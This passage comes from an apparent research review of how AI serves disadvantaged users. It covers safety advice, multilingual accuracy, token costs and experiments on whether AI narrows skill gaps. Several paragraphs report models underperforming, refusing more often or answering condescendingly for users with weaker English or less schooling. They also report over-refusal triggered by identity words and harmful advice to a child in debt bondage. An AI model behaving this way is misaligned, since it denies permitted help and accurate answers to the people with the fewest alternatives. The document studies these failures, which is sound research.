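In the Claude and Gemini families, understanding improved but safety barely changed. The GPT models became safer, but mostly on physical harm. Safety rises more clearly with capability across all 15 models than within these families, since the four weakest models averaged about 2 for safety and the others between 2.6 and 3.1. Greater capability seems to improve safety a lot among the weakest models, but to add little once scores reach about the middle of the scale.

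The mistakes all come from treating the police as safe to call and people as free to negotiate. When a child in debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln asked for help, models suggested talking openly with his father and practising mindfulness. Stronger models also sound more caring. GPT-6.1-sol scored 4.76 for tone and 3.08 for safety, the widest gap of any of the 15 models. This is worrying because users may have nobody else to ask. All 400 requests are in English, which many people in these situations would not use.

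### Accuracy in different languages

Researchers can test whether a model struggles with a language or just doesn't know the answer by asking the same question in the original language and in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 220,000 exam questions from 86 countries in 91 languages. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%.

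| Model | Original language | English translation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7% | 71.2% | +8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5% | 71.3% | +6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5% | 70.2% | +4.3 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 67.3% | 64.7% | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 59.9% | 60.7% | −0.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 45.1% | 50.8% | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 54.5% | 59.2% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 34.7% | 47.0% | −12.3 |

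On average, the best models no longer do worse when people ask in their own language. The frontier models did better in the original language than in English, while most open-weight models did better in English. Some of the frontier models' gain may come from details lost in translation, such as the exact name of a local dish. Questions in subjects like mathematics allow a cleaner comparison because their answers don't depend on the country. On these, Llama 3.1 8B did 16 points worse in the original language and Gemma 4 did 1 point worse, while GPT-5.5 did 3 points better.

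Romanou and colleagues tested models' knowledge of regions by separating widely documented facts from facts found mainly in local sources, such as those about folk practices and minor historical figures. On average, both the frontier models and the open-weight models did about 14 points worse on the local facts. But the drop grew and then shrank as models became more capable. It was 9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for its 70-billion-parameter version, 23 for Gemma 4 and 11 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model that is close to guessing on everything serves all regions equally badly. As it improves, it seems to learn the well-documented facts first, so the gap widens before it can narrow.

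Averages over 91 languages can also hide the worst-served ones. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models' grasp of the languages themselves, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Gemma 3 27B scored 98.6% in the languages with the most data and 66.7% in those with little or none. The largest models from all six families, including the newer Gemma 4, scored 60–69% in that bottom group. Tuning base models into assistants lowered their scores, especially in the languages with the least data.

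*HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, and average accuracy was lower in each of the other eight languages than in English. The best non-proprietary model, Qwen3-32B with reasoning, was 21.7 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the languages with more data. A Zulu speaker who chose it for its high overall score would find it much less accurate than that score.

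Agents that use websites can also perform worse in unfamiliar languages, because each step is another chance for error. In *LoWAgent* (2026), which covers four languages with little training data, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored only 1.5 to 7.3 percentage points lower than in English, while open models dropped far more. For now, how equally AI serves speakers of different languages depends heavily on which model they can get.

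*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) describes an earlier study of 26 languages in which models were better at finding information in long texts in Romance languages, Polish and Russian than in English. The largest gap, however, is between languages with plenty of digital text and languages with hardly any.

### Whether the gap is closing

Translation provides the best evidence of progress across model generations. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested over 50 models by having them translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then comparing the two English versions. The models did much worse with languages that have little data, but the gap shrank with successive releases. Translation quality still had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages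 that is 41% English and about 0.0001% Fijian.

Frontier models also differ widely in how well they translate less-resourced languages. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 out of 100 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones. The next-best model on the African and South American languages scored 43.7. Google has therefore shown that good translation in these languages is possible, though other developers had not yet matched it. A fixed limit on what models can learn from scarce data now seems less likely, but neither test shows what Google did differently.

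Round-trip translation can overstate a model's ability, since a faulty translation may still be translated back into the correct English. Burkert and colleagues therefore also asked models to spot grammatical errors that professional linguists had written to be difficult. Most models did little better than chance, and the best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that translates fluently into Finnish may therefore still accept an incorrect suffix.

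A model's size alone seems to matter less than how much data is available for a language. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested three models on the structure of the world's languages. The largest, GPT-4o, was the most accurate, but its lead was greatest for languages with plenty of data, so its size did not make up for missing text. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the translation results suggest that newer ones have done better than this would predict. Overall, the best proprietary models are closing the gap with English on common tasks, but the gap remains wide in open models and for the worst-served languages.

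### The price of a script

A model that is equally accurate in two languages can still cost more to use in one of them. Models process text in chunks of characters called tokens, and companies usually charge developers by the token. Many systems build tokens from bytes, the units in which computers store text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while a character in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three. The greeting "namaste" takes 7 bytes in Latin letters. In Devanagari it has six characters and takes 18 bytes, about 2.6 times as many.

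The final number of tokens depends on training data, because the system merges common sequences of bytes into single tokens. Merging can remove most of the disadvantage for a language with plenty of text, but not for a rare one. If a message takes 1,000 tokens in English and 3,000 in another language, 10,000 such messages would cost $50 in English and $150 in the other language at a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens. A model with a fixed input limit can also process only a third as much of the other language at once. Greater capability doesn't change this by itself, although developers can redesign how they split text into tokens.

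### How users describe themselves

A model can answer the same question less accurately for one user than for another, even when both write in the same language. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before factual questions and varied the imagined user's English proficiency, education and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 were less accurate for users who had weaker English, had less education or came from outside the United States. The models also refused to answer these users more often, and some of their answers were condescending. If current models still do this, they give their worst answers to the people with the fewest other sources of information.

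But real users rarely begin by describing themselves. Haq and Saldías compared prompts that stated the user's identity with prompts written in a group's dialect, using about 26,600 responses from two small open models. When a prompt said that the user was Black, the models refused more often and their answers matched the reference text less closely. When the prompt was written in African American English or Singaporean English instead, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers matched slightly better, but the answers were also less filtered and more negative on subjects such as religion and politics.

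So safety filters may react more to particular words about identity than to the content of a request, refusing some users too often and protecting others too little. However, this experiment only simulated dialect, by putting one instruction such as "hit me with a quick lil' one-sentence response" in front of a standard prompt. Neither study followed real people with limited English or schooling, whose questions may be harder to understand in ways a biography can't imitate.

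### Translation, speech and assistive uses

The case for capable models is strongest where people would otherwise have no help. A migrant with a letter from a landlord, for example, may have to choose between a model's translation and not understanding the letter. For someone in that position, the rise in translation quality for languages such as Kinyarwanda is a large gain, even if German speakers still get better translations.

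Similar reasoning applies to disability. A blind person can photograph a medicine label and have a model read it aloud, and a deaf person can follow a conversation through live captions. Someone whose speech strangers find hard to understand can use a system adapted to their voice, and a person with an intellectual disability can ask for an official form in simpler words. These uses depend on capability, because captions that get every fifth word wrong are tiring to follow and a misread dose is dangerous. Such tools also remove barriers that people without disabilities don't face, so the same improvement in a model could be worth much more to a disabled person.

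Average accuracy is a poor measure of that benefit. Haq and Saldías point out that speech recognition works less well for some dialects and regional varieties of English. A system trained mainly on typical voices may also work poorly for the people who need it most. Blind users often can't check a description against the picture, so a confident mistake harms them more than it would harm a sighted user. They may find a model that flags when a photograph is too blurred to read more useful than one that is right slightly more often.

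## When AI help narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users

The access claim applies the reasoning behind assistive tools to differences in skill. If AI supplies what people lack, it should help the least skilled most. Most of the well-known experiments comparing people with and without an AI tool found that weaker performers gained more, narrowing the gap. A smaller number found that the gap widened.

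### Supplying a skill or demanding one

In a hypothetical example, two workers score 40 and 70 out of 100 on a task without help. An AI then writes an answer worth 75, and both workers send it unchanged. The 30-point gap between them disappears because the AI has supplied the skill that separated them.

Suppose instead that the AI gives advice. It makes ten suggestions, and each worker has time to act on five. Five of the suggestions would each raise a worker's score by 4 points, and the other five would each lower it by 4. The stronger worker picks four good suggestions and one bad one, and rises from 70 to 82. The weaker worker picks two good ones and three bad ones, and falls from 40 to 36. The gap grows from 30 points to 46, even though both workers received the same advice.

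Most real uses of AI combine the two effects. Someone who asks for a draft email still has to notice any factual errors in it, so whether AI narrows the gap depends on which effect is larger for the task.

### Support agents, writers and consultants

The best-known example of AI narrowing this gap comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who provided technical support by chat for a business software company. The company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average. They rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth of agents but barely changed among the most skilled fifth, whose conversation quality fell slightly.

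The tool used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. Its developers trained it further on the company's past conversations, giving more weight to those of the best agents, and this extra training is probably why such an old model was useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool worked by exposing weaker agents to the practices of stronger ones, who had little to learn from their own methods. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. Managers chose who got the tool and when, so the rollout was not randomised, but a randomised pilot with about 50 workers had similar average effects.

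In professional writing, the AI could do nearly the whole task. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and randomly offered half of them ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 in early 2023. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and people who wrote worse without it gained more.

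In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 management consultants, some of whom had access to the 2023 version of GPT-4. On 18 consulting tasks that the model could do well, quality rose by 43% among consultants who started below average and by 17% among those who started above average. The relative gap therefore narrowed. The absolute gap did too, unless the stronger group started out more than about 2.5 times as good as the weaker one, which is unlikely among consultants at a single firm.

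A randomised trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba looks like an even stronger case of levelling. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year's experience. For four weeks in January and February 2024, about half of them had an assistant, based on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access raised customer ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 points for the highest-rated fifth.

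The true narrowing is probably smaller than estimated. Agents selected for a bad month usually do somewhat better the next month by chance, and agents selected for a good month do somewhat worse. Comparing them with agents in the same fifth who didn't have the assistant should correct for this. But ratings for the bottom fifth with the assistant rose by 0.80 points in total, so an effect of 0.81 implies that similar agents without it didn't improve at all, which would be surprising.

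The ratings also measure only how customers felt about the service. Ni and colleagues checked whether customers came back with the same problem within three days. The assistant made no detectable difference for the lower four-fifths of agents. Weaker agents became quicker and more pleasant to deal with, but they didn't solve more problems. For the top fifth, slightly more customers came back when agents worked with the assistant.

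All these tasks suit the levelling mechanism. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence up to September 2025, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that more than 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. On simple tasks, novices tended to gain more, sometimes by submitting the AI's text unchanged, but the evidence on complex tasks was mixed. Counting published experiments may therefore overstate how much AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users in ordinary work.

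### An education gap in Argentina

Experiments inside one company also miss much of the inequality the access claim is about, because companies hire people with similar qualifications. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, instead recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 from survey panels. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished secondary school and had either not started a further course or completed less than half of one. The other 654 had completed more than half of a university or college course.

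Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a café. They had to study a short report containing text, a figure and a table, then write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The task needed no specialist knowledge. A randomly chosen half of participants could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The experiment ran from September to November that year. The researchers had already loaded the report into the assistant and gave a brief tutorial, so participants needed neither a subscription nor much knowledge of how to start.

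Two-thirds of the score was for content and one-third for writing. The table gives scores in standard deviations (SD), with the average of the less educated group without AI set to zero. The follow-up was a set of questions everyone answered without AI immediately after the task.

| Group | Task, no AI | Task, with AI | Follow-up, never had AI | Follow-up, had AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less education | 0 | 1.242 | 0 | 0.171 |
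| More education | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.300 | 0.371 |
| Gap | 0.548 | 0.139 | 0.300 | 0.200 |

During the task, AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 SD and the more educated group's by 0.834 SD, which narrowed the gap by 0.408 SD, or about three-quarters. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction is roughly 0.17 to 0.65 SD, so there is good evidence that the gap narrowed, but "three-quarters" is a rough figure. Less educated people with AI also scored far above more educated people without it.

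The share of less educated participants who found the root cause of the business problem rose from 49.5% to 84.1%, while the share of more educated participants rose from 64.7% to 88.1%. The gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to 4, so better prose doesn't explain the result. An AI model graded the answers, which might have biased the scores towards text written by AI, but its scores correlated above 0.9 with those of two students who graded a tenth of the answers by hand.

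About a third of the people who qualified for the experiment didn't finish it, though dropout was similar with and without AI. The researchers also suspected that 13% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI had used it anyway, which would make the measured benefit of AI too small.

The chat logs contain some evidence of both mechanisms. The two groups sent about the same number of messages, just under three on average, and asked for help with about the same share of the task. Around two-thirds of users asked the assistant to write the reply, which explains how people with little practice at business writing could catch up. But more educated users gave more specific instructions and were about 10 percentage points less likely to paste in the AI's full text. Cruces and colleagues think this helps explain the remaining gap of 0.139 SD, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

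### When stronger users gain more

The clearest evidence that AI help can widen the gap comes from small businesses in Kenya. Otis and colleagues (2026) gave entrepreneurs an AI business mentor based on GPT-4 and found no significant average effect on revenues or profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well did better with the mentor, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did worse. According to *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026), the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but differed in which advice they acted on. This is a real case of the second invented example. An owner has to put a business strategy into practice, and may lose money by following a bad suggestion.

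The evidence on programmers is mixed. Cruces and colleagues describe a study by Daniotti and colleagues (2026) of more than 160,000 developers, in which experienced developers became more productive with AI and early-career developers gained little, if anything. They also describe three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% and less experienced developers gained more.

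The methods may explain the difference. Cui's team studied what happened when companies gave people a tool, while Daniotti's team observed developers who chose for themselves whether and how to use AI. Daniotti's data ended in 2024 and covered several generations of coding tools, so the result does not reflect any single model. Experienced developers may have chosen better tools or better occasions to use them. That would still matter for inequality, because most people outside experiments also choose for themselves, but it would not mean that the same tool helps experts more.

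A third possibility is that AI changes which skill matters. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students in Texas, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. The paper doesn't specify the model version or the date. Students with ChatGPT averaged 56% on the final exam, and the others averaged 48%.

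Skill in using AI significantly predicted who gained from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. The study defines this skill as the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them. Beginners could gain a lot, but only if they had it. On this evidence, AI leaves the gap between good and weak students roughly as it was and adds a new one based on skill in using AI.

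The paper contradicts itself about how that skill was measured, which is a serious weakness. One part says students rated their own skill before the experiment, while another says they didn't and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. A self-rating might partly reflect confidence or enthusiasm. Also, twenty students without ChatGPT dropped out, compared with nine who had it, so the students who took the exam were no longer two randomly chosen groups.

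In another part of the experiment, some beginners with ChatGPT also received a roadmap of which topics to cover and in what order. They averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners without the roadmap, and the standard deviation of their scores fell from 22 to 14 percentage points. The roadmap seemed to help students with little AI skill most, although this pattern and the higher average were only weakly significant. An extra hour of study a day made no difference, so weak users may have needed guidance on what to ask more than they needed time.

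### What remains without the tool

If a tool only does the work for people, the gap should return as soon as they lose access. In the Argentine experiment, most of the gap did return. The follow-up asked participants to explain the root cause of the problem to their boss and answer two multiple-choice questions. The more educated group led by 0.300 SD among people who had never had AI, and by 0.200 SD among those who had used it for the task. This difference of 0.1 SD could be due to chance, whereas the gap during the task had shrunk by about 0.4 SD.

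But no group was worse off on average from using AI, and the less educated group kept a gain of 0.171 standard deviations. This is weak evidence of learning, because the questions came right after the task and concerned the same business problem. Someone could answer the main question by remembering what the assistant had just written.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Cruces and colleagues divided its potential users by how much of the task they asked for help with and how long they spent on it. Among those who asked for a lot of help, quick and slow workers did about equally well, at 1.97 and 1.88 SD. Without the assistant, the slow workers in this group scored 0.73 and the quick ones 0.07. People who spent a long time but asked for little help scored 0.49, so most of the slow workers' advantage was associated with time on the task. However,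 participants chose their own pace, and conscientious people may both spend longer and score higher.

Dang and Nguyen report that, in an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), secondary school mathematics students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better at practice problems but worse in the exam after losing access. A version designed as a tutor, which withheld answers, largely avoided this harm.

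The two experiments are less contradictory than they look, because the Argentine participants had to remember a problem they had just worked on, while the students had to solve exam problems without help. Practice is also worth doing only for what it teaches, so getting the answer from GPT-4 defeats its purpose, whereas an employee who uses GPT-4 to write a good email to their boss has still done the task. The Argentine experiment would be a fairer comparison if participants had returned a month later to diagnose a different business.

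Customer support provides evidence over a longer period. The tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied sometimes broke down, leaving agents without suggestions for minutes or hours. Agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats roughly 15–25% faster during outages than they had before getting it. The improvement grew with months of exposure and appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare and may have coincided with easier questions, and the researchers could measure only speed during them, not whether agents solved the problem. Even so, the result is hard to explain if agents had only been copying the suggestions.

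Support agents who followed the AI closely tended to learn more, while getting answers from it harmed students. One plausible reason is that an agent who sends a suggested reply sees within seconds how the customer reacts, and handles similar problems the next day. A student who copies a solution gets no feedback until the exam.

### Whether it matters who checks the AI's output

Dang and Nguyen propose that one factor, which they call the judgement burden, explains most of these results. It is the expertise and effort a person needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output, and it depends on how much output quality varies and who is responsible for checking it. If users have to check the output themselves, stronger users should gain more because they know more. If an organisation checks it beforehand, weaker users should gain more because they receive knowledge they lacked without having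 to judge it.

They tested part of this in a first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024/25, students received podcasts, question-and-answer sheets and study guides for the macroeconomics half. The lecturer generated these materials from the course documents with Google's NotebookLM, and a teaching assistant the students knew checked them. The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. The comparison covers 170 students, 85 in each year.

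The estimated effect is the change in the half with the materials minus the change in the half without them. The share of marks below 60%, an important grade boundary in Britain, fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in macroeconomics, which had the materials, and rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in microeconomics, which did not. This gives an estimated reduction of 24.7 percentage points. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth of students, as the theory predicts.

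Nearly half of that 24.7-point effect, though, comes from worse results in microeconomics rather than better ones in macroeconomics. Students may have moved revision time to the half with the new materials. Dang and Nguyen argue against this because students' marks in the two halves became more closely related, but that change could be due to chance. More importantly, no group received the same materials unchecked. The weakest students might have gained just as much from any extra podcast.

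The other experiments are a better test of the theory because they differ in who did the checking.

| Study | AI used | Was there a check or filter before users saw the output? | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3, 2020–21 | Partly, through training on the best agents' chats | Weaker agents |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT, early 2023 | No | Weaker writers |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | No | Weaker consultants, on suitable tasks |
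| Ni and colleagues | Qwen, early 2024 | Partly, through training on company chats | Weaker agents |
| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1, 2025 | No | Less educated people |
| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | Stronger entrepreneurs |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Various coding tools, to 2024 | No | Experienced developers |
| Anand and Idan | Free ChatGPT, version unknown | No | Skilled AI users |
| Dang and Nguyen | NotebookLM, 2024/25 | Yes, by a teaching assistant | Weaker students |

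AI can clearly narrow the gap between weaker and stronger users even when the organisation doesn't check the output. Writers, consultants and the Argentine participants all had to judge the output for themselves, and the weaker ones still gained more. The theory can explain this through its other component, the AI's reliability on the task, because there is little to check if nearly every answer is good. But then reliability explains most of the narrowing, and who checks matters only when reliability is poor.

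The consultants offer the most direct evidence for this reading. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports that on a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability, consultants with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without it. They had the same model as the colleagues it had helped on a different task, and nobody checked its output in either case, so only the task can explain the change from benefit to harm. This average loss doesn't establish that weaker consultants lost more, but it does show that even highly skilled people can miss the AI's mistakes.

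Using Alibaba's data, Ni and colleagues compared the problem the AI had identified with the one the agent finally recorded. The weakest fifth of agents used suggestions in 40.4% of chats when the two matched and 37.0% when they didn't. For the strongest fifth, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. Neither group screened out many mismatched suggestions, and the strong agents were hardly better at it. The weak agents still received better ratings.

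The judgement burden also can't explain why the strongest agents got worse. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted how these agents worked. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant seemed to spend longer away in other chats and reply more slowly to the customer they had left. The evidence for the longer absences is only weakly significant. If this explanation is right, the gap at Alibaba narrowed partly because top agents did worse, which better design might prevent and few people would count as a success for the access claim.

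The Kenyan results fit the theory well, because open-ended business advice varies in quality and the entrepreneurs had to choose which advice to use. The results for the Texas students fit only partly. The students did their own checking, which the theory says depends on knowledge of the subject, but skill in using AI predicted who gained and subject knowledge did not. The roadmap also reduced the spread of scores without anyone checking what ChatGPT wrote. The theory gives no reason to expect one of the two results for programmers over the other, because developers have to review AI-written code themselves in both.

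Bastani's school experiment involves a different problem. Getting answers without doing the work hurt the students, so they might have learned just as little even if a teacher had verified every answer GPT-4 gave. The tutor version helped by withholding correct answers, which is nearly the opposite of handing over checked materials.

A more modest version of the theory remains plausible. Weaker users tend to gain more when they can use the AI's output as is, and stronger users when its value depends on what the user selects or asks for. Checking the output beforehand or using a more reliable model can make it usable as is. To find out which matters more for students, researchers could give two groups the same AI-generated materials, checked for one group and unchecked for the other, and compare the results of weak and strong students. In the economics course, producing and checking the materials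 took about two and a half hours over five weeks.

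## How the gap changes as the tool itself improves

Most experiments on weaker and stronger users tested a single AI tool, so they can't show whether a better tool would have narrowed the gap further. Comparing experiments doesn't settle this either, because the workers and tasks differ as well as the models. A few researchers have instead given similar people different models for the same tasks.

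### Translators with 13 models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) recruited 300 professional translators to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help, then five more with either no AI or one of 13 language models, assigned at random. The largest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models' training compute varied by a factor of just over 100.

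With each tenfold rise in a model's training compute, translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7. The time saving was 21.1% for translators who were slower than the median on the first text and 4.9% for faster ones. Merali calls these groups low-skilled and high-skilled, and concludes that the least skilled gain most from larger models.

A tenfold rise in compute saved slower translators about 90 seconds per text and quicker ones about 21, but this fourfold difference is exaggerated because the slower group had more time to save. Merali seems to have divided both savings by the same overall average of roughly 425 seconds. But his regression implies that, with a model of average size, the slow group took about 600 seconds and the quick group about 235, so they saved about 15% and 9% of their own time. Better models still helped the slow group more by either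 measure, but its percentage saving was less than twice the quick group's. The quick group's saving is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Speed is a doubtful measure of skill, since a slow translator may just be careful. Merali didn't break down the results by the quality of the first translation, or show whose later grades improved most. The experiment therefore provides decent evidence that better models narrow the gap in speed, but almost none about the gap in quality.

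### A cap on quality

A year later, Merali's second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), reported a larger experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, such as choosing a steel supplier, analysing a website test or planning a response to a public relations crisis, took about 26 minutes on average. Each person worked either without AI or with one of 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more raised the payment from $15 to $30.

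Tasks took about 8% less time for each year of model progress. But Merali's calculation included people without AI and treated them as if they had a model from November 2022, so the 8% mixes the benefit of a better model with the benefit of having one at all. Among AI users only, a tenfold rise in training compute cut time by about 6%. The margin of error runs from 16% faster to 6% slower, so this is much weaker evidence than the translation experiment provided.

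More surprisingly, which model people used made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, and the same kind of experts graded the answers. These grades rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it. For people with AI, the estimated change per tenfold increase in compute was −0.03 points, with a range of about −0.33 to 0.27, so their work clearly improved more slowly than the models' own.

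People with weak models improved on a draft that would have scored between 3.3 and 3.7. People with the strongest models turned in worse work than the model could have produced alone, even though submitting the model's answer would usually have earned them the bonus. Merali concludes that users limit the quality of strong models' output by pulling it back towards their own level.

The experiment doesn't show why. Users may not have recognised the better answer, or they may have given the model only part of the information it needed. The second explanation would fit the finding that quality did rise with compute in translation, since a translator can paste in the whole text and doesn't have to decide what to ask, as a consultant does.

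The gap can also grow while the average stays the same. Suppose the AI's answer is worth 6 and everyone would score 3.5 alone. If a third of them submit the AI's answer and the rest ignore it, the average is about 4.3, and the two groups are 2.5 points apart. Merali reported results by profession and type of task but not by skill, so we can't tell whether something like this happened. He has since started building ECONbench, a standing panel of professionals who will do standard tasks whenever a major model comes out. He could use it to answer the question if he measures the participants' skill beforehand.

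### When people do better than their AI

People using a good model can do better than the model does alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, which put them above GPT-4o alone, and Llama raised it by 16.

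Two differences may explain why only one study found a cap. GPT-4o was less far ahead of its users than Merali's strongest models were of theirs, and people can check an answer to a maths question more easily than a crisis plan. But both studies found that much of the difference between models disappears once people use them. GPT-4o led Llama by 32 points when the models worked alone but by only about 8 in how much they helped users, and that smaller difference was uncertain.

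AI narrowed the gap between users in this experiment too. Riedl and Weidmann report that the variance in ability shrank by 59%, so the standard deviation fell by only about 35%. Part of the narrowing occurred because the best users were already close to full marks. Riedl and Weidmann also found no difference between GPT-4o and Llama in whether weak or strong users benefited more, so the better model raised everyone's results somewhat without making the group more equal.

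Riedl and Weidmann separated skill at answering questions alone from skill at working with AI. The two were only moderately correlated, at 0.34. An advantage in solo skill helped less than half as much once people had AI, while skill at working with AI helped more on questions that the model tended to get right. They expect stronger models to make skill at working with AI more valuable. People better at working with AI tended to write prompts that took account of what information the model had and what it still needed, though this association may not be causal.

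Some theoretical work explains how people can fail to benefit when a model improves. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), users benefit immediately only from progress on tasks they already give the AI. If a new model is 20 points better at spreadsheets and 50 points better at reviewing contracts, someone who uses it only for spreadsheets gets none of the larger improvement until they discover it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that people adjust their own effort to how good they think the AI is. They may stop checking its work if they overrate it, or keep doing tasks it does better if they underrate it.

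Beginners may find it harder to discover that the tool has improved. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 27,000 chatbot conversations and found that skilled users took on harder tasks and questioned the answers more. They ran into more failures than beginners, but usually noticed them. Beginners more often had conversations that seemed to end well but had missed the point. The users chose their own tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skill. But someone who doesn't notice a wrong answer has little reason to try a better model or a better question.

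### Two workers and one AI

A simple model shows what would happen if people always recognised the better answer. Two analysts score 3 and 5 when they write a report alone, and each submits either their own report or the AI's, whichever is better. When the AI's reports score 2, neither analyst uses them and the gap is 2. When they score 4, only the weaker analyst uses them, and the gap falls to 1. When they score 6, both analysts use them and the gap is 0.

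Now suppose they also have to present the report to a client, which the AI can't do, and the value of their work is the report's score multiplied by the presentation's score. The table compares a case where the weaker report writer is also the weaker presenter with one where the weaker writer is the better presenter. Each cell gives the weaker writer's result first.

| AI's score on reports | Report only | Presentation skills of 2 and 3 | Presentation skills of 4 and 3 |
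|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 6 and 15 | 12 and 15 |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | 8 and 15 | 16 and 15 |
| 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 15 | 20 and 15 |
| 6 | 6 and 6 | 12 and 18 | 24 and 18 |
| 10 | 10 and 10 | 20 and 30 | 40 and 30 |

If one analyst is better at both tasks, the gap shrinks from 9 to 5 as the AI catches up with the better writer, then grows again to 10. Once both analysts use the AI's report, their results are 2 and 3 times its score, so each additional point adds 2 to one result and 3 to the other. The analysts now differ only in how well they present, and a better report makes that skill more valuable.

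If the weaker writer is the better presenter, the order reverses, and the person who was behind by 3 ends up ahead by 10. Someone who compared only the size of the gap when the AI scored 2 and when it scored 4 would see it fall from 3 to 1, and could miss that the analysts had changed places.

### Why inequality can fall and then rise

Benzell and Myers (2026) work out the general case in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*. In their model, a better AI's effect on inequality depends on whether the same workers are good at each task and on how the AI compares with each worker. Their main example, in which a worker's output is the square root of the product of the two skills, gives the same pattern as the table. When the same people are good at both tasks, the gap falls until the AI passes the better worker at the task it automates, and then rises.

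The paper measures inequality mainly as the difference between the workers' outputs, not the ratio. When one analyst is better at both tasks, the ratio of the stronger analyst's output to the weaker's falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and stays there however good the AI becomes. So the weaker analyst keeps the relative gain even as the absolute gap grows past its original size.

Whether AI widens or narrows the gap can also depend on which task it takes over. Suppose one analyst is the better writer, the other is the better presenter, and the AI can present rather than write. When its presentations are worth 4, the better writer's total rises from 15 to 20, while the better presenter's stays at 12. The gap widens from the start because the AI helps the analyst who was already ahead.

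If AI can do both tasks better than either worker, the gap in this model disappears. Benzell and Myers warn against reading this result as a forecast, because it assumes that no other tasks remain. In their analysis, equality comes fastest if AI improves evenly across tasks. If AI becomes superb at one part of a job but stays useless at another, workers still compete on the second part.

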